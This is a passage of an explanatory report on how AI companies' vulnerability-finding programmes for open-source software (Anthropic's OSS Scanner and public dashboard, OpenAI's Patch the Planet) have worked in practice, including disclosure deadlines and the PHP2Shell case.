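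Roughly four in five reports, then, did not lead to a recognised vulnerability, which is close to curl's proportion. Mozilla could accept this partly because it has paid security staff and an established process for sorting bugs, and partly because the reports were quick to check. Mozilla's engineers told Anthropic that they trusted its reports because of the minimal test cases, detailed proofs of concept and candidate patches. With a minimal test case, an engineer can run a small file and watch the browser crash instead of following a long argument about why it might. Mozilla wrote its own fixes, so the candidate patches seem to have been more useful as explanations. Mozilla also told Anthropic which kinds of crash it cared about, and Anthropic adjusted what it sent.

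Mozilla had seen several hand-checked reports before it agreed to this. A project with two volunteers could ask for the same evidence, but it would still need time to handle 112 reports.

### OSS Scanner

On 8 October 2026 Anthropic began offering unreviewed reports to other projects through OSS Scanner. It explained in *Launching an opt-in vulnerability-finding service for open-source software* (2026) that it did so because its models were producing candidate vulnerabilities much faster than people could check them.

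Anthropic modelled the service on OSS-Fuzz, which does the same job with fuzzers. A core maintainer applies, and if Anthropic accepts the project, its models scan the code periodically. AI agents cross-check the findings without human review. Anthropic then emails the maintainers a bundle of reports, with code to reproduce each flaw and a patch where possible. Maintainers can tell Anthropic which inputs to treat as hostile and how to rate severity. Anthropic's *OSS Scanner* recommends the service for projects that already keep up with verified reports of serious flaws, and acknowledges that many projects can't.

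Unreviewed findings have no deadline. If Anthropic later validates one by hand, Pogorelec reported, a 90-day period may begin when it tells the maintainers.

The first figures on report quality were good. Penetration testers examined 97 findings of high or critical severity from an early version of the scanner. Of these, 85 met Anthropic's standard for a normal report, 11 were real but duplicates, and one was wrong. *OSS Scanner* (Cornelißen, 2026) quotes Todd Ouska of wolfSSL, an encryption library, as saying that 72 of the 74 reports the project received were valid and that five became CVEs.

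Stenberg counted vulnerabilities rather than real bugs, which is the main reason curl's results look much worse. Counting all real bugs, 41 of curl's 45 reports (91%) were valid. Only five of curl's reports counted as vulnerabilities, and wolfSSL's 74 reports produced only five CVEs. Cornelißen had pointed out in October that Anthropic's test covered only the two highest severity levels, although much of the tedious triage work comes from the lower ones. The curl bundle a month later consisted almost entirely of findings that the scanner had rated low. Stenberg wrote that curl might reconsider taking part if the findings stayed so trivial.

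Cornelißen's main objection was that OSS Scanner shifts the bottleneck from Anthropic to volunteer maintainers, who must check the output of a model that Anthropic itself can't keep up with. The service helps well-staffed projects most, while a library that two people maintain after work has to wait for Anthropic's human reviewers. Its terms make maintainers responsible for checking every report and patch, and cap Anthropic's total liability at $1,000. Without a deadline, a report of a serious flaw can sit unread among minor ones with nobody asking about it.

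All of this is fair, but the service is voluntary, and some maintainers had asked for unreviewed findings before it existed. Stenberg also suspected that if curl hadn't joined, other people with capable models would have found and reported the same bugs. In that case curl would have received many separate reports instead of one large bundle, and a bundle from a single sender should at least contain fewer duplicates.

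### Patch the Planet

OpenAI's support programme supplies people as well as models. Through Patch the Planet, which OpenAI launched with Trail of Bits on 22 June 2026, selected projects get a security engineer for a week. The engineer first asks the maintainers what they need. Before reporting a finding, the engineer reproduces it, compares it with the project's documentation and threat model, checks for duplicates and reassesses its severity. Trail of Bits also writes patches, which the maintainers can refuse.

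In the first week, Trail of Bits opened 64 pull requests (proposed changes to a project's code) and filed 51 issues across 19 projects. Maintainers had already merged 37 of the pull requests and closed 19 of the issues with a fix. These figures understate the security work because they leave out the findings that Trail of Bits reported privately. But many of the pull requests did not fix vulnerabilities. Some added automated security checks to python.org or new features to RustCrypto, a set of encryption libraries, and the firm thought such work was arguably its best contribution. The maintainers of aiohttp, a Python networking library, wrote and merged eight fixes themselves within hours.

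Although the programme was designed around fixing bugs, it was finding them faster than they were being fixed. By early November 2026 it covered 72 codebases and had reported 2,055 issues, according to Trail of Bits. Maintainers had merged patches for 472 of them (23%), and 1,376 (67%) had no patch yet.

Participants' comments on Trail of Bits' website are enthusiastic. One maintainer wrote that the findings were all correct and the patches needed only minor tweaks, whereas other AI reports were "almost always wrong about the security model of our project". Another praised the reports for avoiding the usual wordiness and overconfidence. A third was pleased but warned that "it will take us a while to get through them all". Trail of Bits uses these comments to attract more projects, so it is unlikely to include unhappy participants. But the maintainers praise accurate severity and concise writing,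 which Stenberg found lacking in the OSS Scanner reports. Curl also takes part in Patch the Planet, which Techzine found notable because Stenberg is one of the best-known critics of AI-generated reports.

### Free tools and paid work

OpenAI and Anthropic also give maintainers access to their models. Patch the Planet includes six months of ChatGPT Pro and credits for OpenAI's programming interface. Anthropic offers eligible maintainers six months of Claude Ultra.

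These tools can take over part of the work. Trail of Bits found that even simple AI tools spot duplicate reports well. Filtering out false positives and correcting severity ratings are harder, and work best when a project has written down its threat model and severity criteria. The security documentation of pyca/cryptography, a Python encryption library, was "dramatically effective" at reducing false positives. But someone on the project has to write such documents, and someone has to review the patches. Ben Asher and colleagues advise maintainers to scrutinise an AI-written patch as closely as any other outside contribution.

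A subscription doesn't pay maintainers for the hours they spend fixing bugs. Atlantic Council's *New AI models are pushing open-source security to its limits* (2026) argued that AI developers "must step up" because their models reveal flaws faster than anyone can triage them. Anthropic has given much less in cash than in credits. Its *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* describes a new fund of $35 million in Claude credits for groups that help maintainers, alongside $4 million in earlier donations. TechInformed's *Anthropic launches Project Glasswing to prevent AI driven cyberattacks* reported that the donations went to foundations, with $2.5 million for two open-source security initiatives, Alpha-Omega and OpenSSF, and $1.5 million for the Apache Software Foundation. Divided evenly among the 680 projects to which Anthropic had reported flaws by November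 2026, the $4 million would come to less than $6,000 each.

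## How have the commitments held up in practice?

Anthropic keeps a public dashboard of the vulnerabilities its models have found in open-source software, so outsiders can check whether it has kept some of its promises. The table compares Anthropic's figures for 2 November 2026 with those for late May, which Garrity, of the security firm VulnCheck, took from the dashboard's first version.

| | Late May 2026 | 2 November 2026 |
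|---|---|---|
| Candidates | 23,019 | 37,966 |
| Reported to maintainers | 1,596 | 5,087 |
| Of these, checked by an outside firm | 467 | 1,862 |
| Of these, sent directly by Anthropic | 1,129 | 3,225 |

A candidate is any crash or suspected flaw that Claude finds, before anyone has checked it. The outside firms try to reproduce candidates, judge whether they are real and write the reports. By November they had reviewed 6,376 candidates and confirmed 6,009 (94.2%).

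That rate is high, but "valid" findings include flaws that someone had already reported and real bugs that a maintainer is unlikely to fix, for instance because an attacker could hardly ever reach the code. The firms judge validity before the maintainers see the report, and Anthropic warns that the firms are sometimes wrong. It considers the number of patches a more reliable measure. The programme prioritises critical and high-severity findings, so the rate may not hold for the 31,590 candidates that no firm has reviewed.

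Anthropic's models are finding candidate vulnerabilities much faster than the company can report them. Between late May and November, the models found about 15,000 more candidates, while Anthropic made about 3,500 more reports. Garrity had estimated that clearing the backlog would take 2.4 years at the early pace. The backlog has since grown by about half, to nearly 33,000 unreported candidates, though many of them would be ruled out if checked.

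The firms had confirmed 6,009 findings, but only 1,862 had gone to maintainers by that route. Known duplicates explain part of the gap, and Anthropic says it is also holding back many confirmed bugs for lack of capacity. These flaws have no deadline, because the disclosure window opens only when the maintainer receives a report. This fits badly with Anthropic's case for a 30-day window, because if other people's models are likely to find the same flaws, users are worst off when the maintainer hasn't heard of them. However, Anthropic also promised not to swamp maintainers, and it says it considers their existing workload when deciding whom to contact.

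By the November count, maintainers had acknowledged 3,635 of the 5,087 reports (71%) and, as far as Anthropic knew, patched 629 (12%). The 12% understates how quickly maintainers patch, because many of the reports were recent. A fairer test is the 1,596 reports Anthropic had sent by late May, more than five months before the count. Even if all 629 patches were for those reports, maintainers would have patched only 39% of them. Anthropic has since removed duplicates, which would raise the percentage, but some of the patches must be for later reports, which would lower it.

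The dashboard lists 733 public identifiers (230 CVEs and 503 GHSAs). This is not a count of fixes, because one finding can have both kinds of identifier, and some findings have an identifier but no patch.

### Reports without an outside check

Anthropic sent maintainers 3,225 reports, nearly two thirds of its total, without having an outside firm check them. This is consistent with its promise of human review only if its own staff checked most of those reports.

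Garrity said maintainers had requested all 1,129 direct reports in the first dashboard. By November, maintainers seem to have requested only some of the direct reports, and the dashboard doesn't show how many.

This affects deadlines as well as quality. If nobody at Anthropic reviewed the direct reports, those reports have no publication date, and Anthropic's deadlines cover only 37% of what it has sent.

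### The hash ledger

Anthropic also publishes evidence about findings that are still secret. For each one, it writes a document with the project's name and the flaw's location, description, severity ratings and reproduction steps. It then runs the document through SHA-3-512, a hash function that turns text of any length into a fixed-length string. The same text always produces the same string, changing one letter produces a completely different string, and nobody can practically recover the text from the string. Anthropic lists the string in a public ledger, which had 7,349 entries in November. After the disclosure window closes, Anthropic normally publishes the document, and anyone can hash it and compare the result with the string in the ledger.

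A match between a description and its hash proves that Anthropic had written that exact description by the time the hash appeared. Anthropic therefore can't wait for someone else to publish a flaw and then claim to have known about it, or raise a severity rating afterwards undetected. A match doesn't prove that the flaw is real or that the ledger is complete. The date beside each entry is weaker evidence than the hash, because it comes from Anthropic's own records and may be earlier than the day the hash was computed. Only someone who saved an old copy of the ledger can confirm when an entry appeared.

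A finding's hash stays in the ledger even if Anthropic withdraws the finding. Three totals, including the number of reports sent, were lower in November than in October. Anthropic explained that many reported findings had turned out to be duplicates of its other findings. It had presumably reported the same bug twice to some maintainers.

Garrity found that the first version omitted a FreeBSD flaw that Anthropic had used to introduce its Mythos Preview model, and that it linked only 14 findings to CVE numbers although all 27 published ones had them. The November dashboard lists the FreeBSD flaw and has a long table of CVEs. Garrity also objected that the ledger gave severity labels without the CVSS measurements behind them. Claude had rated flaws as more severe than the human reviewers did, and outsiders could not see why.

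### Overdue reports

More seriously, Garrity found in mid-2026 that ten flaws had passed the 90-day deadline without Anthropic publishing them. Another 168 would reach it within a month. Garrity wrote that Anthropic's response would show whether the ledger was "a genuine commitment".

In November Anthropic acknowledged that some high- and critical-severity flaws had stayed private for more than 90 days. Anthropic gave the maintainers 30 more days to fix them, according to 凤凰网's *AI找漏洞太快* (2026), a Chinese news report on the new deadlines. From 1 January 2027 the company will publish any that remain unpatched.

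Anthropic didn't strictly break its policy, because its deadlines are only aims. Publishing a large batch of serious, unpatched flaws might also have done more harm than missing the date. But a deadline works only if the maintainer expects the finder to keep it. Some maintainers have now seen 90 days pass without consequence, so they have less reason to take a 30-day deadline seriously. Anthropic's conduct will therefore matter a good deal in January, when both the postponed publications and the first reports under the new rules fall.

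### Figures for OpenAI and Microsoft

OpenAI's nearest equivalent to the dashboard covers only one programme, Patch the Planet. By early November, maintainers had merged patches for 23% of the issues the programme had reported, about twice Anthropic's share. This comparison makes OpenAI look somewhat better than it should, because the programme also supplies engineers and many of its early code changes did not fix vulnerabilities.

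The website Anti Abuse lists individual vulnerabilities that OpenAI found, including 34 in FreeBSD, ten in Apple's Safari browser and six in dnsmasq, a small program that many home routers use. Two of the dnsmasq vulnerabilities, CVE-2026-4890 and CVE-2026-4892, are also on Anthropic's dashboard. Both companies seem to have found them, so adding the companies' totals would count some flaws twice.

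Microsoft's bootloader announcement gave CVE numbers that outsiders could check, but it covers only one project from early 2025, so it can't show how Microsoft has since handled the vulnerabilities its AI finds.

### The PHP vulnerabilities

The best-documented test of OpenAI's approach concerns PHP, a programming language that runs more than 70% of websites by some estimates. On 21 October 2026, PHP's maintainers released fixes for two vulnerabilities, known as PHP2Shell, that could let an attacker run code on a web server without logging in. Each scored 9.2 out of 10 for severity. Both were in memory management and error handling, which nearly every request to a PHP site uses.

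*Today's PHP Security Release, and How We're Strengthening PHP Security* (2026), by the PHP Foundation, which funds much of the work on PHP, describes how the repair of one flaw was delayed. A developer noticed the first signs of the flaw in 2024, while fixing a problem found by an outside audit, but nobody had a working attack then. The security team drew up several possible repairs, each with a serious drawback, such as breaking existing software or requiring changes to many extensions. The team made decisions by consensus and couldn't agree, so the work stalled and restarted for months, which the Foundation called "a structural failure".

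The security firm Calif began auditing PHP on 30 July 2026 as part of Patch the Planet. Using OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, it found a way to exploit a vulnerability, which it reported on 11 August. OpenAI independently reported the same root cause that day, and Wiz, a security company owned by Google, sent its own report on 24 August. *PHP2Shell* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Wiz used its own tool along with GPT-5.6 Sol and Google's Gemini 4 Argon.

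Three reports in two weeks are good evidence that rediscovery can be fast, although OpenAI was paying for Calif's audit and Wiz used one of the same models. Calif gave the model less credit than OpenAI did, saying that knowing PHP's history had mattered more.

Because of the reports, the Foundation's security staff made the fix their top priority and eventually worked through weekends. Since 1 July the PHP security team had also published 15 CVEs and worked through more than 100 reports that were invalid, duplicated or impossible to reproduce. *How the PHP Security Team Handles Your Reports* (Daubois, 2026) explains that a team member reads each report and tries to reproduce it before giving a verdict.

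Meanwhile OpenAI and its partners, including Wiz and the internet infrastructure company Cloudflare, prepared protections in private. This worked for about ten weeks and then failed two days before the planned release on 22 October. Constantin (2026), in *A structural failure*, gives the sequence:

- At about 15:00 UTC on 20 October, the two CVE numbers began circulating online with a wrong release time and an exaggerated severity score. No technical details leaked at this stage. The Foundation moved the release forward by a day, but not further, because distributors were still packaging the fix and many users would have had no easy way to install it.
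- At about 20:00 UTC, Calif published a video of its attack working. It had done so by mistake and deleted the video, but copies spread.
- Early on 21 October, Chainguard, a company that distributes secured software packages, released versions containing the fix before everyone else. Attackers could now study the fix while most users were still waiting for it.

It is unclear whether anyone rebuilt the attack before the patch came out. *PHP says AI review of critical bugs first sparked alarm in August* (Greig, 2026) reported that the Foundation saw several supposed proofs of concept circulate on the evening of 20 October and identified none that worked. Cloudflare saw attempts to exploit the flaws, but these may have failed. Some of the damage didn't depend on a working attack. Cybersecurity agencies in the EU and Britain advised organisations to take systems offline, and companies and governments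 shut down hundreds of websites.

*How the security community found the PHP flaws but stumbled across the finish line* (Krazit, 2026) called the process in some ways a model for cooperation between researchers and AI companies, but said it broke down "at the moment of truth". The Foundation was harsher about Chainguard, accusing it of disregarding "weeks of work by many parties". Chainguard did not respond to Greig's request for comment. The source of the first breach remains unknown, but the other two came from organisations that had good reason to know about the flaws early.

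Two days after the October patch for PHP2Shell was released, someone disclosed another critical PHP flaw, and the updates meant to fix it didn't come out until 19 November (Arghire, 2026, *PHP Readies Critical Security Updates to Patch Another RCE Flaw*). Those updates repaired seven critical flaws, one of which existed because the October patch was incomplete (Arghire, 2026, *PHP Patches Seven Critical RCE Vulnerabilities*). Several well-equipped companies had worked privately on that patch for ten weeks.

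### What the two policies would have required

The release came 71 days after Calif's report. This delay broke no commitment, because OpenAI sets no deadline. OpenAI published alongside the maintainers, as it normally does.

If Anthropic had made the same report on the same day, 11 August, its 90-day deadline would have fallen on 9 November, and PHP would have met it with 19 days to spare. Under the rules for 2027, PHP would have missed the deadline. The initial 30 days would have ended on 10 September, and a 14-day extension would have moved the deadline to 24 September, almost four weeks before the patch was ready.

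Anthropic would almost certainly not have published then, because its policy allows more time for unusually complex fixes and this one qualified. So in the most serious case so far, Anthropic would have chosen the date at its own discretion rather than following the deadline. A shorter deadline would probably not have produced a good patch sooner, given how hard the staff were already working and that their first fix was incomplete.

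The two years before August 2026 support the opposite conclusion. The PHP team had found the problem itself, so no outsider was waiting to publish it, and the team put off a difficult choice that a deadline might have forced. But without a known attack, an outsider who found the problem might have struggled to convince anyone it was urgent. A demonstration that the attack was possible finally got the work moving.

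### Who hears first

On the day of the PHP release OpenAI proposed a procedure for critical flaws in widely used software, based on its experience with PHP. Zorz (2026), in *AI-found bugs are expected to rise, and OpenAI has a five-stage response*, describes the stages:

1. Maintainers, researchers and technical partners confirm the flaw and build a fix. They use AI models to look for ways around the fix and for related flaws.
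2. Affected organisations get early notice, so that a hosting company can test a temporary defence, for example, or a distributor can adapt the fix for older versions.
3. Governments hear about the flaw. In the PHP case these included the White House's Super Intelligence Force, CISA and international partners.
4. Once the fix and the publication plan are settled, maintainers inform more distributors, providers and operators.
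5. After the patch comes out, those involved publish guidance and help people install it.

Under a proposed procedure, OpenAI would choose whom to tell early based on an organisation's role in protecting others, the time it needs to prepare and its ability to keep a secret. Comparable organisations should face the same criteria, and maintainers would have the final say. This is a stronger commitment than OpenAI's general policy, which allows it to inform agencies without the maintainer's consent. OpenAI is still asking maintainers and others how long disclosure windows should be.

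Under the plan, the timetable would change if a flaw leaked, attacks began or work on the fix stalled, and each participant would get only the information its job requires. Restricting information would not have helped much in the PHP case, because a distributor can't package a fix without having it, and Calif, as the finder, already had the attack.

Early notice benefits the customers of large providers most. A site behind Cloudflare could have protection before the patch, but a small site with its own server had to wait for the patch. Anthropic faces a similar choice with Project Glasswing, which gives selected organisations early access to Mythos Preview to look for flaws. In May 2026 it loosened the confidentiality rules for these partners, which lets them warn more people but also makes leaks more likely.

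Even strict secrecy would not have protected every PHP site, because the October patches covered only versions 8.2 and later. Greig cited an analysis that found 5.1 million internet addresses running PHP, at least 758,000 of them on versions that no longer receive updates. Greig also cited an estimate by Cisco's security researchers that about half of vulnerable systems might never get the patch. OpenAI has asked whether governments or operators should be able to use a vulnerability to repair systems they own or manage but can no longer log in to. In the long run, it envisages constant scanning of the whole internet that would either warn a site's owner or patch the system directly.
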